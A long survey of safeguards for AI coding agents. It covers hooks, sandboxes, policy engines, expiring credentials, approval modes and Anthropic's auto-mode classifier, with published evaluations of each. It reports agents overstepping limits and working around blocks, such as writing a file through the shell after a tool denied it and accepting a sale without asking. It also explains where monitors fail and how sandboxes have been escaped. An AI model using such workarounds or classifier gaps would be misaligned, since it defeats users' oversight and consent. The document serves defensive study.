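A related design puts a proxy between the agent and its tools. Uppala's proxy removes forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it, then checks each call in case the model names a tool that wasn't on the list. The rate of forbidden calls was 0% for all three models, a result the design would produce with any model. The proxy added about 1.5 milliseconds in a local test. It doesn't help if the agent can delegate to another agent with broader permissions.

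A hook does not cover anything that happens after a permitted call begins. Ruth's hook would allow the command that runs the tests, and a test written to delete her photographs would then do so without any further tool call. There is also a gap between the check and the action, so a path may be harmless when the hook inspects it and point somewhere else a moment later. Older security tools that intercepted programs' requests to the operating system had flaws of this kind, and Li and colleagues argue that hooks have them too.

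Li and colleagues rated eleven types of defence against Anderson's criteria:

| Defence | Non-bypassable | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Marking outside text as data | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank its instructions | Partly | No | No |
| Training the model to separate instructions from data | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks on tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
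| Tracking or isolating untrusted information | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limiting which capabilities the agent holds | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A dedicated language for runtime rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting violations before they happen | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sandbox on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top four defences act through the model, and the other seven outside it. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues write that defences expressed as model input fail all three criteria, so the two "partly" entries in the first column are slightly more favourable than their argument supports.

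Some entries in the lower part also hold only under certain conditions. A hook is non-bypassable only for the calls that pass through it. It is tamper-proof only if the agent can't edit the settings that install it, and in bypass mode all three agents could write to their own settings files. The experiment didn't test whether the programs would then adopt the changed settings. The full marks for sandboxes seem generous on verifiability. Researchers have proved the correctness of a small kernel, seL4, but agent sandboxes generally run on ordinary operating systems, which are far larger.

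Developers can prove properties of a small part of the harness, including a part that enforces rules written in a policy language. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core functions have machine-checked proofs. The core checks each call against the state of the task and uses up any approval before the tool runs. The proofs do not cover the reviewer's judgment, so a call can have a valid approval that the reviewer should not have given.

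### A sandbox with network rules

A sandbox moves the check from the tool call to the operation. Whenever a process tries to open a file or make a network connection, the operating system allows or refuses the request under rules set beforehand. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents this as an alternative to asking the user about every shell command. Claude Code uses bubblewrap for this on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, and according to Anthropic the restrictions also cover any script or program that a command starts. With a sandbox, the test runner can still start the harmful test, but the operating system refuses to delete Ruth's photographs because they are outside the project folder.

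The sandbox sends network traffic to a proxy that runs outside it. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks each requested domain against an allowlist and prompts the user when a domain is new. If the settings are correct and the boundary holds, the file rules prevent sandboxed commands from modifying anything outside the listed folders, and the network rules prevent them from connecting to unapproved domains.

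A sandbox's guarantee applies only to what runs inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the host. Anthropic notes that other approaches, which enclose the whole Claude Code process, restrict those too. On Linux, blocking Unix domain sockets (channels between programs on the same machine) requires an optional filter that Anthropic lists as a separate installation. Without it, a sandboxed command might use an unrestricted program to act for it, much as Miller's Bob did with Alice. Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, reports in SC Media that the company's researchers presented seven sandbox escapes involving popular coding tools. In these escapes, trusted software outside the sandbox interacted with the restricted agent.

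How much a sandbox restricts an agent depends heavily on its defaults. The software firm makandra notes in *Claude Code Sandbox* that commands can by default read anything in the user's home directory but write only to the project. It advises against relying on the sandbox as a boundary against malicious code, a more cautious verdict than Li and colleagues' three "yes" entries. In Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, an empty list of allowed domains allows every domain, though a developer might expect it to block them all.

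Strict settings make daily use less convenient. Bike4Mind's *CLI Sandbox*, the documentation for a smaller coding agent, explains that version-control commands that update a project's metadata need a trusted operation outside the sandbox. When switched on, the agent's network filter blocks unknown domains until the user adds them, so a task can stall because one package comes from an unfamiliar host. In return, commands that stay within the sandbox can run without constant approval requests.

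Developers can ease the friction by allowing more domains. Bike4Mind's default list includes GitHub and several package registries, which most programming tasks need. But anyone can open a GitHub account, and a rule that checks only the domain allows access to a stranger's repository as well as Ruth's. A sandboxed command that can read private files and upload to an allowed site can still leak them. Anthropic warns that this applies to any isolation that permits outbound traffic.

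### Permitted actions that are still wrong

Even a sandbox with no gaps can't keep the assistant within its scope. Ruth's sandbox must allow edits to the repository, so the operating system will let the assistant delete the leap-year test as well as repair it.

Karliner's column in SC Media gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices and is allowed to read the financial records and propose corrections. If the agent concludes that changing a supplier's bank details would resolve a discrepancy, it needs separate authorisation to make that change. A sandbox that only controls whether the agent can reach the accounting service would allow the change along with the permitted work.

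*Kairos* (2026) explains why a stricter monitor does not fully solve this. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where the idea for it came from, which a monitor can only estimate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can specify completely in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block an action will therefore block some legitimate work or let some attacks through.

*Kairos* instead lets the agent proceed but holds back the effects of its actions. File changes can go to a staging area until a later check approves them. An email can't be recalled, so it has to be held before it is sent, and if the agent needs the reply, it has to wait too. If the check refuses a held action, the monitor must tell the agent, or the agent will continue as though the action had happened. Ruth could then review the assistant's changes before they reached her repository, with more evidence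 than she had when she wrote the rules. The later check still needs some basis for deciding which changes she wanted.

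## Rules and credentials that decide each tool call

A hook or proxy can stop any tool call that passes through it, but someone has to write the rules for which calls to stop. A policy engine is a program that applies those rules. It checks each proposed call and its arguments against them and returns a verdict, usually to allow the call, deny it or ask a person.

### Three calls through a short policy

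Suppose Ruth adds a tool for sending email so that the project assistant can answer questions from the library's users. She then writes this policy:

| Effect | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Edit file | The path is the release settings file |
| Ask Ruth | Send email | Always |
| Allow | Read or edit file | The path is inside the repository |
| Allow | Run tests | The command is exactly the one Ruth specified |
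| Allow | Read issue | Always |
| Deny | Any tool | No rule above matches |

The engine goes down the list and stops at the first rule that matches. The assistant first proposes an edit to the leap-year module. The file is inside the repository and isn't the release settings file, so the third rule allows the edit. Next, the assistant tries to write to a startup file in Ruth's home folder. None of the rules for edits covers that path, so the call reaches the last line, which denies it. Finally, the assistant proposes an email to the user who reported the bug. The second rule matches, so the harness waits for Ruth's answer.

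The order matters because the release settings file is inside the repository. If the third rule came first, the engine would allow edits to that file. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine that prevents this mistake by checking every rule that forbids a call before any rule that allows one. A Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a numerical limit, a list of accepted values or a text pattern. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so a tool from a new MCP server stays unusable until someone writes a rule for it.

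After blocking a call, Progent can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message to the model. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. This helps the agent finish legitimate work, but it also encourages workarounds like the one Gemini CLI's model used when it wrote a file through the shell after the file tool rejected the call.

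Path matching also has to account for symbolic links, which can lead from a path inside the repository to a file outside it. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a gate that resolves these links before checking the file's real location.

### A rule that depends on earlier calls

Ruth's repository folder contains a private file that lists unfixed security flaws. The assistant may read the file but must not send email afterwards, so she adds a flag called "private read", which starts as false. The engine sets the flag to true whenever it allows a read of the private file, and a new rule at the top of the policy denies all email while the flag is true.

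| Calls in order | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|
| Send email, read private file | Ask Ruth |
| Read private file, send email | Deny |
| Read private file, edit changelog, run tests, send email | Deny |

This rule is crude. Once the assistant has read the file, it can't send an email that mentions only the leap-year fix. The rule also has gaps, since a test could still send the file over the network. If the flag resets with each session, the assistant could also copy a flaw into its notes file today and email it to someone tomorrow.

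### Rules about what a command does

Rules about tool calls don't cover what a shell command does once it starts. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command before deciding whether to accept its effects. The command runs in a disposable layer that keeps its changes apart from the real files, while a tracer records its requests to the operating system. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request until Tether has checked it. Tether commits the file changes if the policy permits the recorded actions and discards them otherwise. Under a policy that forbids deletions outside the project, a test written to delete Ruth's photographs would delete them only in the disposable layer.

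In the paper's main example, an agent may read a company's server inventory and may upload status reports to an outside site, but must not upload the inventory. The agent uploads a report, copies the inventory over the report file, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second.

It can tell them apart because it keeps a sensitivity label σ(r) for each file r and a label T for the agent's context. Slightly simplified, the labels change as follows:

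Reading r into the context: T becomes T ⊔ σ(r)

Copying r to d: σ(d) becomes σ(r)

Writing from the context to r: σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T

For labels in a single ranking, such as "public" below "sensitive", ⊔ returns the higher label. The copy gives the report file the inventory's label, so the upload rule, which accepts only public files, blocks it. T doesn't change, because the copied text never reached the model, so the agent can still upload other files. Printing the inventory would have raised T too. A fuller version of the rule also checks T and would then block every upload except those to approved hosts, much as Ruth's flag does.

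Sistla and colleagues wrote the rule language in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that adding a permissive rule never cancels an existing denial, that no rule can bypass a policy marked as required, that the order of the rules doesn't matter, and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. A developer can also describe a forbidden state and try to prove that the policy excludes it in runs of any length.

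These proofs cover actions such as "copy" and "upload", but not the step in which Tether infers those actions from the recorded system requests. Sistla and colleagues tested that step by generating chains of file operations with known results, carrying them out through randomly chosen shell mechanisms, and checking the verdicts against those results. The inference is deliberately cautious. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a copy even if the two files have nothing in common.

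The evaluation used two collections of coding-agent runs, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, with 344 attack runs and 1,590 benign runs in total. All the tasks used the same policy, and only the starting labels differed. Tether blocked every attack in scope, with false-positive rates of 2.3% on the first collection and 5.0% on the second. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as a harmful change to a file the agent is supposed to edit. It also excludes attacks that pass through databases or background services, whose internal state Tether doesn't trace, although Tether can block all contact with them. This result is good evidence that tracing closes the gap around shell commands, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks of all kinds would fail.

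### Permissions that run out

Enforcing Ruth's limit of twenty test runs requires a count instead of a yes-or-no permission. *Agenra* treats permissions as grants with quotas. In its main example, an agent has to send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. The developer declares which tool extracts the public fields, which directory lookup supplies Alice's address, and how many sends are allowed. Each call needs a grant in both the user's list and the application's list. Only the designated lookup can fill in the address, so an injected document can't redirect the report by claiming that Alice has moved. Agenra counts each call against its quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore the quota if the tool fails, because a send that reported an error may still have gone out.

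Quotas make policies hard to revise, because widening one grant can block calls that used to work and allow calls that were forbidden. Suppose a task may delete files A and B once each. The policy's first grant allows one deletion of B, and its second allows one deletion of A. Agenra counts each call against the first matching grant with quota left, so deleting A and then B works. If a developer then widens the first grant to cover either file, deleting A uses up that grant, and deleting B fails because the second grant covers only A. The agent can also delete A twice, which the old policy didn't allow.

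A better rule for choosing which grant to use up can't fully solve this. Suppose one grant covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each works once. If the agent's first call is on A, the engine has to choose a grant before the next call arrives. If it uses up the first grant, a later call on B will fail, and if it uses up the second, a later call on C will fail.

*Agenra* instead checks each revision before anyone installs it. The checker looks for a proof that the new policy can allow every call the old one could, in runs of any length. In a test on 51 revisions that the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that kept every legitimate workflow and none of the 30 that broke one, taking about a tenth of a second per revision. The result assumes that calls run one at a time and that outside services respond identically under both policies. A certified policy may still be unsafe, since a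 revision that allows two emails instead of one also keeps every old workflow.

### Who writes the policy

In Agenra, the developer writes the policy, and Tether's evaluation used one policy for every task. Neither arrangement suits an assistant whose work changes from hour to hour, because a policy broad enough for all of Ruth's requests gives most of them more permission than they need. Progent has a language model write a policy for each task. The first version of that policy is based only on the tool descriptions and the user's request, so no outside text can influence it.

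This first policy is often too narrow. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says, so the agent at first needs permission only to find the email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs permission to read mail and post to Slack, so the model proposes a new policy. But if one of the messages contained an injection, the same kind of update could add permission to forward the inbox to a stranger.

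Progent compares the proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, an update takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver checks this relation by deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. Updates that only narrow the agent's permissions can take effect automatically, but any update that allows a new call needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

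In tests with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in emails, files and other data an agent reads. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent.

These figures don't test the guarantee, however, because Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Most of the improvement came from the model's first policy, which reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% with no updates. When a security-conscious reviewer examined the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which suggests such review would be practical.

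*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious text in a tool result could cause Progent's update step to loosen the rules. Comparing the policies answers this objection only if the approver recognises the bad expansion. The paper also objects that the guarantee depends on a complete and correct policy. This is harder to answer because the solver checks a new policy against the old one, so it can't show that the first policy was already too broad.

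AC4A, an access-control system for agents that use tools or browsers, also has a model write a policy for each task. According to *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the policy once, from the user's request and the tool descriptions, and doesn't revise it as results arrive. This removes one way for outside text to affect the rules, but a task like the one in Alice's email would need permissions that the model couldn't foresee.

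### Credentials that expire

The service that receives a request verifies its credential, which adds a check outside the harness. A shell command that bypasses the harness's rules can still do only what the credentials it finds allow on that service.

Amazon Web Services' guidance for agent developers, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, recommends temporary credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes, each with a session policy that limits it to the current task. If the assistant has to upload a new release file to the project's cloud storage, its credential could permit writing only that file and expire after 15 minutes. For rare operations that need broader permissions, AWS suggests granting them on request and withdrawing them automatically when the operation ends.

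AWS also recommends a permission boundary, which sets the maximum permissions an agent's account can have but grants none itself. If a hijacked agent rewrote its own policy to allow everything, the boundary would still limit what it could do. Further conditions can restrict requests to certain regions, hours or private networks, which makes a leaked credential less useful.

AWS suggests using logs of an agent's past activity to generate a policy for the permissions it needs. This is a practical start, but logs can include actions the agent should not have taken, and they omit permissions that only unusual tasks require. AWS also warns against widening permissions whenever an agent hits an access error, since people tend not to remove the added permissions later.

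A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential works, but not what the agent does with it in the meantime. Jing's gate goes further by issuing a single-use credential for one approved action. The credential specifies the operation, the exact file, the arguments and a digest of the content. A changed or repeated request fails, even if the policy would otherwise permit it. Verification takes more computation as the gate is used, because the current version searches its entire record of credentials each time.

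### Passing permissions to a sub-agent

When an agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive no more than the overlap between its parent's permissions and the needs of the subtask. The harness has to compute this overlap, since the parent may itself be following an injected instruction. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines a scope as four sets: the resources R, the types of action A and the classes of data D that an agent may use, and the combinations of actions X that it must not perform. The scope S of a sub-agent combines the scopes of its parent and its role:

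S = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ keeps only the actions both scopes permit, and ∪ keeps every prohibition from either. Suppose the assistant may edit the date module and the changelog but may not send email, and it starts a sub-agent whose role allows editing the changelog and sending email. The sub-agent can then only edit the changelog.

Limits on quantities need separate treatment. If the assistant has used fifteen of its twenty test runs, a sub-agent with a fresh allowance of twenty would defeat the limit. Muruaga therefore starts each sub-agent's count at what its parent has already used, and proves that the possible damage can't increase from one step of a delegation chain to the next. The proof covers a single chain, so two sub-agents started in parallel could each use the remaining five runs unless they share a counter.

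Prohibited combinations apply to the whole session. If "read confidential data" and "send outside" are a prohibited pair, an agent that has done either one cannot do the other. Muruaga's system also records a statement of the task's purpose at the start, listing the resources and types of action the task may involve, and compares each action with it.

The evaluation covers 3,154 cases from the AgentDojo, ASB and InjecAgent benchmarks. In its most demanding part, Muruaga simulated a successful injection by having the test program insert the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. In AgentDojo's four domains, 75% to 100% of the data thefts succeeded without the system, and none succeeded with it. The system also blocked all 544 data-theft cases from InjecAgent. Comparing actions with the task's purpose reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6%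 to 4.0% and that of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%.

This is stronger evidence about enforcement than an ordinary attack-success rate, which also depends on how well the model resists. But the inserted calls were fixed in advance, and a real attacker could look for a call that fits the permissions. The system could allow such calls because it checks types of action and resources but leaves individual arguments to other tools. Muruaga also warns that broad types make a harmful action more likely to overlap with the task. For example, if a sub-agent is allowed to edit the changelog, this system wouldn't stop it from adding a false security notice there.

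The checks were fast, with 99% taking no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle machine. More seriously, they lowered the task completion rate across 949 pairings of a task with an injection, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 points in the other.

### How much permission a policy leaves unused

If a model ignores an injection, an attack benchmark records a safe run, even if the policy would have allowed the attacker's call. Sharma and colleagues designed Ajar to measure this unused permission without running the agent. For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, Ajar replays part of a correct solution and then offers the defence several possible next calls. Some of them are necessary for the task, and others have the wrong tool or the wrong arguments. The main score is

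leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded calls offered

The weight is 1 for reversible actions that affect only the user, such as an extra read, and rises to 27 for irreversible actions that involve money or other people.

In one task, the agent must adjust a rent payment to 1,200, the correct amount according to the landlord's notice. Progent, with a policy written by Claude Sonnet 5, allowed that amount but also allowed 0 and 0.01. CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each argument came from, refused all three amounts, including the correct one.

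The table gives results for defences that used Sonnet 5 and for two reference policies that Sharma and colleagues built from the benchmark's solutions. Permission Assistant and Claude Code's auto mode have a model judge each call directly.

| Defence | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Benchmark attacks permitted | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: right tools, any arguments | 0.355 | 100% | 99 of 609 | – |
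| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.301 | – | 74 of 581 | −3.4 points |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 71.5% | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |
| Progent | 0.103 | 90.2% | 34 of 609 | 0.0 points |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 70.0% | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 96.1% | 25 of 609 | −11.3 points |
| Reference: right tools and arguments | 0.002 | 91% | 1 of 609 | – |

Progent and AC4A leave agents with about the same amount of permission, but AC4A prevents them from completing over a third of the tasks, while Progent prevents none. Rules can evidently be equally tight without being equally useful. Progent's updates seem to tighten its rules without making them less useful. When Sharma and colleagues froze Progent's first policy, leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.161, while the share of needed calls that it allowed barely changed.

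The ranking of the middle four defences is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap and repeated runs give different scores. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules about what a task needs. Auto mode's figure is the least comparable, because Ajar could score only the calls that Claude Code's agent did not refuse to propose, and because auto mode is designed to block dangerous actions, not harmless but unnecessary reads. Still, every defence left far more open than the reference policy that checks arguments exactly.

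### What a gate cannot determine

Jing studies the limits of a single gate on Linux. A separate program translates each shell command into an operation, its targets and the identity of the program involved, so the gate doesn't interpret commands itself. The gate then allows the action, denies it or asks. Jing ran 65 test commands with and without the gate and compared the files before and after. Without the gate, 25 commands had effects they should not have had, but none did when the gate was in place. The gate blocked no harmless command.

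The gate also gave the expected verdict on all 61 cases in a fixed list, but Jing points out that a developer could tune the rules to pass such a list. He therefore introduced 50 faults into the gate, one at a time, to see whether his tests would detect them. The tests missed four, including one involving the entry for "su", a command that switches to another user's account, in the list of privileged programs, so a policy can pass every test and still lack a rule that nobody thought to test.

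*Agenra* contains a similar omission. The rule for the report task requires the email's text to come from the tool that extracts public fields. It doesn't specify what goes into that tool, so the agent can run an attacker's document through it and send the result to Alice. Another rule closes this gap, but the engine could not indicate that the rule was missing.

Other limits come from the commands themselves. Jing's translator can't list the actions in a pipeline, where one program feeds its output to another, or in a command that builds part of itself while running. It marks these as undecidable instead of guessing. The gate also can't follow state from one statement to the next or detect effects outside the file system. It can use a digest to detect that a script has changed, but the digest doesn't show what the script will do. Running the script, as Tether does, reveals more but requires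 tracing every command.

Neither method reveals the purpose of an action. If the assistant writes to the user who reported the leap-year bug, a helpful email and a misleading one can have the same recipient and subject and a similar length. Ruth could limit the recipients and forbid attachments, but no condition on the arguments would reliably distinguish the two emails, so her policy has the engine prompt her for approval.

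## Approval by people and by classifiers

Ruth can judge the assistant's email because she knows whether its explanation of the leap-year bug is right and what she has already promised the user who reported it. An approval request lets her apply that knowledge to one action before the assistant takes it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) calls this step runtime approval and cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of it.

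*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several alternatives to asking the user to approve individual tool calls. Claude Code shows a file edit as a comparison of the old and new text. Devin, another coding agent, presents a plan before it starts and the finished change at the end. Codex and Gemini CLI can ask the user to widen their permissions. Approving a whole plan spares the user many interruptions, but that one approval also covers steps the user hasn't seen.

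### Permission modes

A permission mode sets which actions an agent can take without asking first. Claude Code has six:

| Mode | What happens to a call that no rule has settled |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks before most edits, shell commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Certain file operations go ahead, and other actions still need approval |
| Plan | The agent reads and plans without editing source files |
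| Auto | A second model, the classifier, decides in the user's place |
| Don't ask | Claude Code denies any call that would need a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs without a check |

According to Anthropic, deny rules and explicit ask rules apply before the classifier, so a rule like Ruth's for email would still prompt her in auto mode. Sub-agents inherit their parent's mode if it is accept edits, auto or bypass. A downloaded project can't set a risky mode for its user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if it specifies auto mode, and starts in Manual if the file specifies bypass.

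Developers can also require approval for only some actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such a policy for agents that run scientific computing jobs. The agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without approval. It always needs approval to write elsewhere in the home folder, because those writes could change its own permission settings. It also always needs approval to submit a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands.

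### Remembered answers and the Muse case

Many approval prompts offer to remember the user's answer, and how much that answer covers depends on what the harness stores. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026), a study of eight agents, gives an example from Gemini CLI. A user permanently approves a chmod command that changes who can read or alter one note. The harness stores only the command's name, so it also allows a later chmod command on a different file.

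A remembered answer caused trouble for Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, in September 2026. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how Robb let Muse, Meta's personal agent, handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer his home address and agreed on a pickup. When the buyer arrived that night, an automated message from Robb's account confirmed that Robb was there.

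He later went through the records with Meta. *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that Muse had asked him for either one-time or permanent permission to message interested buyers, and that he chose "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing the pickup address, which he had entered himself. He still expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer. Meta found no breach of his privacy settings and, according to Robb, promised to explain the permission more clearly.

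People agree on Marketplace sales by exchanging messages, so permission to send messages also let Muse make a deal. The prompt apparently didn't make that clear to Robb. In *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Meta states that purchases need approval every time, while for other tasks users can choose how long a permission lasts. A time limit would have done little for Robb, since the buyer came within a day. It would have helped more if Muse had asked separately before accepting a price or disclosing an address.

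Muse made a different kind of mistake with another item, when it suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged this as the agent's error, and a clearer permission prompt wouldn't have prevented it.

### Approval fatigue

Asking every time avoids the problem of remembered answers, but people who answer dozens of similar prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they pay more attention to plans, though they may also reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted.

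Many users skip some or all of the approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run unprompted, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

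Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command they were shown. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. These included 800 that testers had approved, and the classifier allowed only six that testers had refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

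Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than Ruth has, since none of their own work was at risk, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more serious limitation is that a clearly dangerous command is an easy case for a classifier, so the study provides little evidence about commands that are dangerous only because the user didn't ask for them.

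Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the comparison wasn't controlled, since people may use the two modes for different work.

### How Anthropic's classifier decides

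Suppose Ruth switches the assistant to auto mode. Calls to Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and searching files skip the classifier, because those tools are on a fixed list of allowed tools that can't change anything. Ruth's narrow allow rules still apply, and edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier. The classifier checks the remaining calls, including shell commands, web fetches, external tools, new sub-agents and file changes outside the project.

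The classifier receives Ruth's messages and the assistant's tool calls. The harness removes the assistant's prose so that it can't influence the classifier's decision. It also removes tool results, which keeps a stranger's issue or email from reaching the classifier directly. But without those results, if the assistant tries to cancel a job that Ruth never named, the classifier can't determine whether the job number came from a query or the assistant invented it.

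Anthropic tried other combinations. Adding the prose and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Leaving out the user's messages led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether code is about to go to a public repository and whether a command could discard uncommitted work.

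The classifier's instructions tell it to evaluate what an action would do, not just how the command looks. If the assistant writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should consider the script's contents. More than twenty rules describe actions to block, such as deleting data irreversibly, disabling logs or pushing changes past a required review. The classifier then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic has also added a category of "hard denies", which the classifier should block even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

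The decision has two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err towards blocking and outputs a single token to block or allow the call. If it allows the call, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the model evaluates the same input again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so only the doubtful ones go through the slower reasoning.

The agent receives a denial as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not try to get around the block. The agent might ignore this instruction, so the harness counts denials and goes back to asking the user after three in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the process instead.

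The classifier checks delegation twice. It reviews a task before a sub-agent receives it, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. If this second review finds a problem, the classifier adds a warning for the parent agent but doesn't discard the sub-agent's work.

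### Errors about how far consent reaches

Anthropic measured the classifier on tool calls by its own employees, on overeager actions from real sessions, and on artificial attempts to steal data:

| | Benign calls blocked (10,000 calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

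The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a proposed change to a project. The request didn't mention a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. If Ruth lets the assistant delete one old branch, she hasn't necessarily agreed to let it delete another. She may have approved the first because she knew its contents were already in the release. Anthropic tried rewording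 the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Sharma and colleagues found a related effect while preparing auto mode for their Ajar measurements. When they put the instruction to make a particular call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. Giving a user's explicit request a lot of weight is reasonable, but it becomes difficult when the request is vague and the classifier has to work out what it includes.

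Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic later adjusted the classifier in response, which lowered its miss rate across Apollo's attack sets from 12% to 7%. The attacks were built to find weaknesses, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Other researchers have also reported failures. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

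### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could match and how much was at stake. A fixed policy determined which items the agent was allowed to touch for each request. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only the user's own job for that ticket, although the system also contained jobs with very similar names.

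The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model labelled each action as safe or unsafe under the policy, and a human agreed with the labels on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 actions labelled unsafe and allowed the other 115.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% arises because the 81% includes actions the classifier never evaluated. Of the 115 misses, 51 were file edits inside the project folder, which don't go through the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file where the test environment kept its list of jobs or stored objects. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did evaluate, or 70.3%.

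The rest of the gap probably comes mainly from the tasks. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so almost every decision depends on how far the user's consent extends. On Anthropic's own cases, the classifier most often makes mistakes on this kind of question. It also can't check who owns a job, because it doesn't receive the results of the agent's queries. Ji and colleagues state that their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, since permitted and forbidden targets are this close together far less often in ordinary work.

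The task of removing stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, auto mode still missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions (about 64%), so the high rate doesn't depend on that task. How much the missed file edits matter outside the test depends on the project. Editing a local list wouldn't normally delete anything from a storage service, but many companies manage their servers through configuration files, where an edit can have real effects once another program applies it.

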